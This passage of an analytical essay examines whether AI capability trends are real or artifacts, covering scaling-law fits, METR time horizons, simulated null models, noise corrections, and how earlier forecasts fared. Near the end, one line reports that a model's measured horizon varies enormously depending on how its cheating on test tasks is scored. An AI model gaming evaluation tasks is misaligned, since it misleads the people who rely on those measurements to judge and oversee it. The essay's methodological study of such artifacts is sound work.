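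Much larger errors also leave the exponents unchanged if they are proportional. If every parameter count is too high by a factor c, then A becomes A × c^α and α stays the same, just as a constant proportional error in human times leaves METR's doubling time unchanged. But adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters does affect α, because it changes small models by a larger percentage. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every count by up to 40 million, roughly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. They conclude that Chinchilla's results withstand sizable errors. That is fair for proportional and random errors, but additive errors distort the results most, and an error of this kind contributed to the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results.

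There is also good evidence for the general shape of the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves that also level off at a floor. The power laws had 50 to 100 times less squared error when fitted to loss as a function of the amount of data. They had 5 to 100 times less when fitted to loss as a function of model size, with one exception. Some of the smoothness comes from averaging the loss over millions of tokens, much as METR's results are smoothed by averaging over the tasks in its suite, but averaging alone wouldn't favor a power law so strongly over another smooth curve.

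*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a law fitted on general text or clean medical signals can predict how loss will fall on clinical notes and noisy patient data, with data exponents accurate to within 3%. If other teams reproduce this, it will be better evidence than another close fit to old runs, because an exponent that came from the quirks of one dataset would probably not carry over to another.

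Still, the exponents describe one way of training models and could change with a better one. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a different method of setting initial values and learning rates lowered the exponent a from about 0.5 to 0.42 in small models. Porian and colleagues found that better tuning substantially reduced the loss of small models but barely helped larger ones. Loss still fell as models grew, but part of the original improvement with scale came from tuning the small models poorly.

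## How can simulation show that a trend is an artifact?

Porian and colleagues could explain Kaplan's exponent because they could retrain models, changing one decision at a time. Nobody can rerun six years of commercial AI releases, but an analyst can simulate a history in which ability did not rise steadily, called a null model. The analyst then applies the same selection and fitting as for the real data and checks whether a smooth trend still appears. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's results in a similar way.

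### When a straight line is evidence

A pattern supports a claim about capability only if the analysis would probably not have found that pattern if the claim were false. Suppose an index shows a straight line in 90% of histories with steady progress and in 80% of histories with long stalls. The line is then very weak evidence of steady progress. If the two kinds of history were equally likely beforehand, seeing the line raises the probability of steady progress from 50% to only 53%. If only 10% of stalled histories produced a straight line, seeing one would raise the probability to 90%.

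A simulation estimates these percentages as follows.

1. Invent a history of latent ability, which may be steady, stalled or jumpy. Use the real number of models and their real release dates.
2. Generate tasks and draw scores with realistic errors. For METR's chart, the difficulties could follow Nguyen and Fithian's curve, on which tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard.
3. Apply the suspected selection rule, such as dropping scores above 95% or keeping only record holders.
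4. Run the analyst's full pipeline, including any choices that depended on the data. If the analyst searched for the date at which a trend bends, the simulation must search for it too.
5. Repeat this many times, and record the slope and fit each time.
6. Compare the simulated results with the published ones. If 30 of 1,000 stalled histories give a line at least as straight as the real one, the chance of such a line after a stall is about 3%.

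The analyst should also simulate histories in which the claim is true. If a test for stalls flags 5% of steady histories and 6% of stalled ones, it can barely detect stalls, so a negative result is almost no evidence that progress was steady.

### A stall that disappears from the chart

The following example compares two histories and can be worked out on paper. In one, ability rises by one unit every year. In the other, it stops rising for a year after year 2. Scores on each benchmark follow the usual S-curve with a steepness of 2, and the first benchmark has a difficulty of 1. The year after the best score passes 85%, builders release a new benchmark with a difficulty one unit above the ability of the best models at that time.

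| Year | Steady ability | Stalled ability | Benchmark on the chart | Score in both histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | First | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | First | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | First | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Second | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Second | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Second | 88% |

The charts are identical. The stall doesn't appear because the builders wrote an easier second benchmark in the stalled history, with a difficulty of 3 instead of 4, and models started at 12% on both.

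Now suppose the chart shows only the frontier (the best score), ten equally able models come out each year, and each benchmark has 100 questions. Luck raises the points to about 17%, 58% and 93% on each benchmark, again in both histories. If someone kept testing new models on the first benchmark, its record would rise from about 93% to 94% during the stall, because twice as many models had taken it. With steady progress, it would reach nearly 100%. That difference would help distinguish the two histories, but half a dozen faulty questions would be enough to hide it.

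Retesting an old model is much more informative. On the second benchmark, the leading models of year 2 would score about 12% in the stalled history and 2% in the steady one. An index that used those retests would show almost all of the stall, since the measured frontier would rise by only about 0.05 units in the year of the stall, due to luck, compared with a full unit in each of the other years. In this example, replacing the benchmark hides the stall, and plotting only the best models makes little difference.

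R², the usual measure of fit, can be high even when a stall remains in the data. A straight line through the stalled abilities has an R² of 0.97. A simulation should therefore also record a quantity that a stall would change, such as the smallest yearly gain.

### What each effect predicts

Several of the effects in earlier sections can make a trend steeper, so we can't tell from steepness alone which of them are present. The table gives a more specific prediction for each effect.

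| Suspected effect | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark replacement hides a stall | Old leading models match new ones on the new benchmark | Old leading models score far lower |
| Selective reporting | Published scores rise faster than the full set of results | Both rise at the same rate |
| A changing mix of skills | A speed-up appears only when the index pools different skills | The same speed-up appears within each skill |
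| More models, plotted by their maximum | The record rises while the typical model and the top 10% stay level | All of them rise together |
| Growing contamination | Newer models lose more than older ones on fresh, matched questions | Old and new models lose equally little |
| Metric targeting | Targeted tasks improve faster than related, untargeted ones | Both improve equally |
| A task suite with a built-in slope | The doubling time changes on an independently built suite | Different suites agree over the same years |
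| The wrong scaling formula | The exponent shifts when the analyst drops the smallest runs | The exponent stays the same |

Each observation in the last column counts against only one explanation. For example, if measured capability grows at the same rate on two task suites, the selection of tasks in one suite probably did not produce the slope, but developers could have trained for both suites.

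Comparisons also have to use the same measure. For example, the rough horizons based on OpenAI's research tasks grew more slowly than the benchmark horizons at 80% success but at about the same pace at 50%.

### Adding noise to METR's task times

An analyst can also start with real results and add more of a fault they already contain. METR did this in its March 2026 note to study errors in its task lengths. Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but adding more is easy. If larger errors raise the time horizons, removing the errors would presumably lower them. Statisticians call this method SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate".

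METR multiplied each task's length by a random factor. For a task that n people had completed, the logarithm of the factor had a standard deviation of 0.78/√n, and for a task whose length a researcher had estimated, it was 1.05. METR left the very short SWAA tasks alone. It made 200 altered datasets at each noise level, estimated the horizons again, and fitted the formula

horizon with added noise / published horizon = exp(βλ)

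Here λ is the amount of added noise, and λ = 1 means adding as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing noise, so the corrected horizon is the published horizon multiplied by exp(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. For frontier models generally, METR suggests a cut of about 30% but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. If the right cut is 30%, the published horizons are about 43% too high. If it is 60%, they are two and a half times the correct length. But METR thinks the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

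The noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers only the recent end of the trend. It lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 0.65 doublings, slightly less than leaving out the public tasks did. This matters for a doubling time measured over one year but hardly affects one measured over six years.

The correction also brings the estimates from METR's statistical methods closer together. Four ways of fitting Opus 4.6's success curve originally gave horizons from about 8 to 12 hours. After the correction, they give horizons from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Part of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from how each method responds to noisy task lengths.

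But the size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already had, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. The correction also depends on the formula METR used to extrapolate. With the 36% cut, β is about 0.45, so doubling the noise would raise the horizon by about 57%. If METR had extrapolated along a straight line with the same rise, the cut would have been 57% instead of 36%. The simulated data only cover noise above the existing level, so they can't show which formula is correct at lower levels.

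### How soon would an index reveal an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly they could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress with their index. In their simulations, ability rises at a steady rate until a set date, then faster, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the original pace. In their example settings, 600 models are released over ten years, each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. The program estimates the models' abilities from those scores alone, then fits a line with one bend to the frontier models without being given the date of the bend. It reports an acceleration if the slope rises by more than a chosen factor.

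When every model accelerated and the noise was moderate, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That is plausible for a starting pace of 0.55 units a year. After three months at double the pace, new models would be 0.14 units above the old line, nearly three times the 0.05 units of noise in the paper's example. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the program detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

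When Ho and colleagues simulated progress without acceleration, the program still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the observation period. Short stretches of data probably explain many of these false alarms. If two models come out three months apart and each has an error of 0.05 units, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.28 units a year, which is half the true slope. A program that fits the position of the bend will tend to place it just before a stretch where errors happen to make progress look faster.

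Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely after a doubling as during steady progress. Someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely before the alarm should then raise that to 72%, and someone who thought it was 10% likely should raise it to only 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

A threshold low enough to include the 1.95-fold speed-up in the real data would produce at least as many false alarms. But the real data continue for more than a year after the bend, which should make a false alarm less likely than if they continued for only a few months.

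The simulation also leaves out the most worrying alternative explanation of the 2024 speed-up, the shift from knowledge tests to reasoning tests. Each simulated model has one ability and is tested on randomly chosen benchmarks. To test this explanation, a simulation could give each model two abilities, one rising by 8 points a year and the other by 15, and switch most of the benchmarks from the first to the second in April 2024. If the program then usually estimated a speed-up of about 1.95, the published speed-up would be weak evidence that either ability had accelerated.

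METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic needs a separate simulation because the data and method are different. Its 95% interval excludes steady progress. But if anyone chose October 2025 because the scores seemed to turn upwards then, the simulated analyst must choose a date in the same way. Even histories simulated with steady progress would then show some apparent acceleration, and the simulation would measure how often it reached 1.9-fold.

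### Shuffling the real scores

A null model can also be built from real scores. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of metric targeting and selective reporting by estimating each AI model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that AI developers had used in their announcements and once from ten that they had not. They included only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had used, which equals about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

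To test whether chance could explain this gap, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups and measured the difference again, 100 times for each benchmark used to fix the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groups fairly often differed by as much as the real ones.

This is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also compares levels instead of growth rates. A constant advantage of 0.12 units wouldn't change the trend's slope, but an advantage that grew from zero to 0.12 in one year would account for more than a fifth of that year's measured progress.

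### What a simulation can't settle

A simulation tests only the selection rules its author puts into it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates the AI market, with six companies choosing how to spend their budgets over 40 monthly rounds while an evaluator scores their models on up to 13 benchmarks. Each published score is a running maximum, so it can't fall. If the simulated charts rise without interruption, this rule is part of the reason.

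The simulation's main result is that keeping a benchmark's questions and priorities private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test in the real world. It also acknowledges that the gap partly follows from its assumptions, because the benchmarks reward different skills from those the simulated users value.

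A simulation that reproduces a trend shows only that an artifact could have produced it. With enough adjustable settings, a simulation can reproduce almost any trend, so the settings should come from other evidence. For example, repeated tests of the same model can supply the noise level, and release records can supply the dates of new benchmarks. If an artifact can match the trend only with implausible settings, that counts against it. As discussed earlier, the growing number of models could explain the rise in the Epoch index only if the differences between models released at the same time were implausibly large.

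If a simulation of one rule fails to reproduce the trend, other rules may still have contributed to it. Suppose a trend rises by 15 points a year, with 9 points from real progress, 3 from selective reporting and 3 from contamination. A simulation of selective reporting or contamination alone would produce a rise of less than 15 points a year.

### Leaving one thing out

Some cheaper checks need no simulation at all. The analyst leaves out one benchmark, developer or period, repeats the analysis, and sees what changes.

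Leaving out one task at a time is especially useful when there are few tasks. An analyst could estimate a model's horizon 14 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 14 METR tasks that *How to game the METR plot* singles out.

The same results can provide a rough margin of error, known as the jackknife. If leaving out each of n items in turn gives the slopes s₁ to sₙ, with an average of s̄, then

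standard error = √( (n − 1)/n × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Suppose an index uses five benchmarks, and leaving out one at a time gives slopes of 14, 15, 15, 16 and 20 points a year. The standard error is 4.2 points, mostly because of the benchmark whose removal raises the slope to 20. That benchmark is worth checking, though it may be the only one that measures a skill in which progress is slow.

Leaving out one company's models shows whether a bend depends on that company. In the earlier example of two companies with straight trends, removing either one removes the bend in the frontier. But a bend that depends on one company can still reflect real progress. On nostalgebraist's account, leaving out OpenAI would probably remove much of the 2024 speed-up, although OpenAI's models did improve faster.

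Leaving out a group of models can change how people interpret an effect even when it barely changes the effect's size. Including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration only slightly, but thezvi's argument against a single jump depends on them.

The choice of period can matter more than either. Including data from before 2023, about 100 extra scores, lowers Ho and colleagues' growth rate from 0.55 units a year to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. The forecast for October 2028 then falls from about 4.4 units to 3.8, a difference of more than a year of progress at the faster rate. A real speed-up in progress would also make the slopes differ, so the difference doesn't show that either slope is an artifact, but it does mean that forecasters have to justify their starting year.

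Leaving items out one at a time can miss a fault that several of them share. If Zhu had removed the six suspect anchor benchmarks one at a time, the other five would have stayed in the index each time. The analyst should also remove suspect items together, and should have a reason for suspecting them other than their effect on the slope. Otherwise, an analyst who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that gives almost any slope.

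## Do capability trends predict models released later?

An analyst who has already seen the data can choose a starting year, benchmarks and a curve that fit the data, even without meaning to. This can't be done with models that don't exist yet, so forecasting later models is a stricter test of a trend than any fit to past ones, although a forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons.

Testing a curve on hidden data from the same period can't replace testing it on models released later. Nguyen and Fithian's checks of this kind show how well a curve describes AI models that METR has already tested, but not how well it predicts the next model's time horizon.

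### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss's reanalysis of METR's results, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, illustrates how weakly past results constrain forecasts. Moss estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using four possible curves for ability over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, a quadratic or a power law allows that growth to speed up, and an S-curve levels off. Moss scored each curve by the probability it gave to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie.

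The table gives the dates when each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% probability ranges. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
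| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months at the lower threshold and by 31 months at the higher one. Moss thinks even these ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would do better if the data included models going back to GPT-2. When Moss added the older models, the scores differed by only about 3 points. The older models also put a kink in the trend that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

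The newest results don't show which shape is right either. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week. Moss's straight line, which doubles every 4.3 months, starts at about six hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and would reach 26 hours by September 2026, when Astra came out. The reported figure is about 1.5 times that, but a single horizon estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and METR measured this one on a new task suite. The result counts against an S-curve with a ceiling well below 40 hours, but doesn't distinguish between the other three shapes.

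### The sigmoid dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani published the best-known forecast of a plateau in February 2026. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

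A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR's January 2026 suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to about five and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Even the lowest corrected figure for that model, 7 hours 11 minutes with the public tasks excluded, is above the adjusted ceiling. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the forecast first in a "Hall Of Fame" of sigmoids that people saw too early.

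Ge and colleagues' forecast was fragile because of how they measured error. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. Their sigmoid is off by about 5 minutes on average, and METR's exponential by about 18. A 5-minute error is trivial for GPT-5 but 150 times GPT-2's entire horizon, so a few models from 2025 largely determined the sigmoid, which could follow them closely because it had three adjustable parameters.

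Exceeding one ceiling doesn't show that no ceiling exists. If E is the horizon on a pure exponential and K is the ceiling, the sigmoid that starts out along that exponential is

h = E / (1 + E/K)

When the exponential's value E is a tenth of the sigmoid's ceiling K, the sigmoid is only 9% below the exponential. When E equals K, the sigmoid is at its inflection point and is half the exponential, a gap no larger than the usual uncertainty in one model's horizon. Growth could therefore pass its inflection point before any single model's result showed it, though the results of several models in a row would show it.

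Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to test. It multiplies a sigmoid for base models by a term for reasoning training, so reasoning can sustain overall growth after base models level off. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 could hardly refute it. METR's long-run line would have reached about six hours by June 2026, and each component can at most double after its inflection point, so this model's ceiling would be no higher than about 24 hours. A 40-hour horizon in the autumn would exceed that too, if the reported figure holds up and the suites are comparable.

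However, the model predicts a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. Unless the forecasters define such a breakthrough beforehand, they could use one to explain almost any missed prediction. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes that people who don't trust any detailed model assume by default that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is t / (t + s). Seven years of AI scaling then give a 78% chance of at least two more, but the answer depends on the starting date, and counting only the faster growth since 2024 would give 50%. The post's other examples of plateaus predicted too early, in birth rates and solar power, are also selected, although it does mention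 the airspeed record, which did level off.

### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes a fast scenario for 2025 that he had found reasonably compelling. The comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compare GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of runaway progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits forecasts she published on 14 January. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked a panel about METR's 80% horizon.

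| Forecast | Quantity | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario for 2025 | 50% horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027* | 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 42 min (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| METR's seven-month trend, March 2025 | 50% horizon, February 2026 | About 3 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) | About 40 hours by November, new suite |
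| Cotra, March 2026 | Same | Over 100 hours | Still open |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median) | 3 h 6 min by May |

The third row starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and projects growth at METR's doubling time over the eleven and a half months to Claude Opus 4.6. The forecast was two doublings too low. Marcus recounts that the first models METR added after publishing the chart, o3 and o4-mini, already showed faster improvement than the reported trend.

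METR's original report noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this. Extending those rates in the same way gives between 4.5 and 13 hours for Opus 4.6, so the recent trend predicted better than the six-year trend despite its weaker support. This doesn't show that short trends are reliable in general. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing power. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown so far, but a fit over several years would react slowly to a recent change.

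Cotra's range runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her median in case progress had sped up. By February, Opus 4.6 had made her forecast look far too cautious. According to a copy of her post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the model solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which had about a 1% chance under her January forecast if her January percentiles describe a bell curve on a log scale. Her original range was therefore either much too narrow or not as wrong as she came to think. A result near 40 hours would be at the upper end of that range, and getting from there to 100 hours would take almost five months at 3.6 months per doubling.

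The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will almost certainly be too low. In May, the best measured 80% horizon was only 0.13 doublings below that median, a gap that would close in less than a month even at METR's slow long-run pace. Naam's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview would already exceed the median.

How accurate *AI 2027* has been depends on the measure. Its authors judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A year later, thezvi describes METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up in research at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using company data on real research tasks, says that the scenario overestimated the length of task AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. All three could be right, because the first concerns overall progress, the second the speed of research and the third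 the difficulty of everyday work. According to a commenter on tdo's post, the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may account for part of that miss.

Individual forecasters have also guessed both too high and too low. After the fast scenario did not happen, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

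Ho and colleagues backtested their capability scores by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose an unfavorable date, just before the first reasoning models. Their published scores suggest that the error could have been larger with a different fitting period. The score rose by 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, about twice what their growth rate from before April 2024 would predict. A strict backtest would also re-estimate every score using only the benchmarks available at the time, because later results can change the estimated abilities of older models.

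This record contains far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts. All the rows in the table concern one organization's chart, and most of the outcomes come from a few models that METR tested on overlapping tasks. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For six forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.3. In practice, the record shows that progress in 2025 fell short of the fastest scenarios and that progress in early 2026 beat the long-run trend. Two episodes can't establish which kind of forecast is generally more accurate.

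### Forecasting the loss of a large model

Scaling laws have passed a cleaner test. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI describes how it forecast the model's final loss on a body of internal code. It trained smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss closely matched it.

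Such a long extrapolation can expose a wrong formula. In the previous example, a power law fitted without an irreducible loss came within 0.7% of every data point. But it would predict a loss of 1.77 at ten thousand times beyond the largest data point, where the true value was 2.10, an error of 16%. A forecast over a factor of two would barely have revealed the problem.

OpenAI also controlled almost everything that makes METR's trend hard to forecast, such as the training method, the test data and the date. The success therefore supports only the narrower claim that loss is predictable when a developer scales up one method. In the same report, OpenAI used models trained with up to a thousand times less compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve groups of programming problems, and GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI also chose to publish the result, and outsiders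 don't know how many similar forecasts failed.

### When an artifact predicts correctly

A correct forecast shows that whatever produced the trend has continued, but the cause may not be general progress. Suppose general progress alone would double models' time horizons every ten months, and training on tasks like METR's shortens this to six. A forecaster who extends the six-month trend will be right as long as developers keep adding enough of that training. The forecasts will fail when developers run out of useful training tasks, and nobody could predict this from the forecasts' earlier accuracy.

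Task design can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a suite with unusually easy long tasks, the doubling time of 4.9 months is misleading, but it is still the right one for predicting the next model's score on that suite. A prediction that every new benchmark will start with scores near 10% and saturate within two years could also hold for a decade, because benchmark builders keep choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

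Spending can also sustain a trend, although the improvement is then real. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to try to keep METR's chart rising. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Forecasts that extend such a trend depend on spending continuing to grow.

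A successful forecast on the same test can be weak evidence of general progress, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose a forecast for METR's existing suite would come true 80% of the time if progress is general and 75% of the time if targeting drives much of it. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of general progress from 50% to only 52% after a success. Now suppose the forecast is for private tasks of a different kind that nobody has trained for, and would come true 70% of the time with general progress but 20% with targeting. A success would then raise the probability from 50% to 78%.

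A recent forecast had some success in using one measure to predict results on another. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, according to Naam. That is close to the work week that METR reportedly measured on its new task suite. The index and the suite use different tasks, so a quirk of either is unlikely to explain the agreement. But both consist mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and developers train heavily on such tasks, so training aimed at them could have raised both results.

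A measure that developers can't easily train for would be more informative. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. METR's judgment tasks would therefore be a stronger test of a forecast. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks could be another, if the company keeps the mix of tasks constant.

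### What a forecast must fix in advance

Forecasters can use any disputed choice from the earlier sections to reinterpret a miss, so a prospective test has to settle those choices before the results arrive, starting with the tasks and their human times. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a long task's difficulty than the time one person needs. People can often work on parts of a large project in parallel, so horizons measured in solo time could start to grow much faster without a matching rise in ability. A forecast also has to define its units. Ho and colleagues projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula appears to use 168-hour weeks, so a reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would be off by about two doublings.

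"80% success" also needs a definition. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model, which solves 95% of them, and half are hard, with 45% solved. Its success rate on a randomly chosen task is 70%, but the formula for test scores gives 80% on a task midway between the two in difficulty. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour if it is defined by the midway task, but shorter if it is defined by random tasks. In the discussion of Moss's post, a METR researcher compares estimates for what is probably Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's method gives about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's figure is 42 minutes. The highest and lowest estimates are almost four and a half doublings apart. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition but treated untimed tasks separately, and got horizons about twice as long as METR's.

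The forecaster must then specify which models count. METR warns that it may skip some releases or test them late, so "the best model by December" depends partly on what METR has had time to test. A better forecast would name the companies and cover every flagship they release by a given date, including those that do worse than their predecessors. It would also specify the number of attempts, the software that runs the tests and how cheating is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon could be 11 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how cheating is scored, and that range is wide enough to fit almost any forecast for 2026.

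A forecaster should also account for measurement noise when stating the probability of each possible measured result. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The 95% interval for that one model contains the entire range that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year.

Finally, testing a forecast requires a competing forecast and enough time for their predictions to diverge. Suppose one forecast has horizons doubling every 110 days and another every 196 days, both starting from the same model. If each measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, the predictions should differ by at least a factor of four before we use a single new model to choose between them. They take about 16 months to diverge that much. Testing several models on fresh tasks could distinguish the forecasts sooner, but a single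 model released next month would not, even if one forecast predicted its result accurately.
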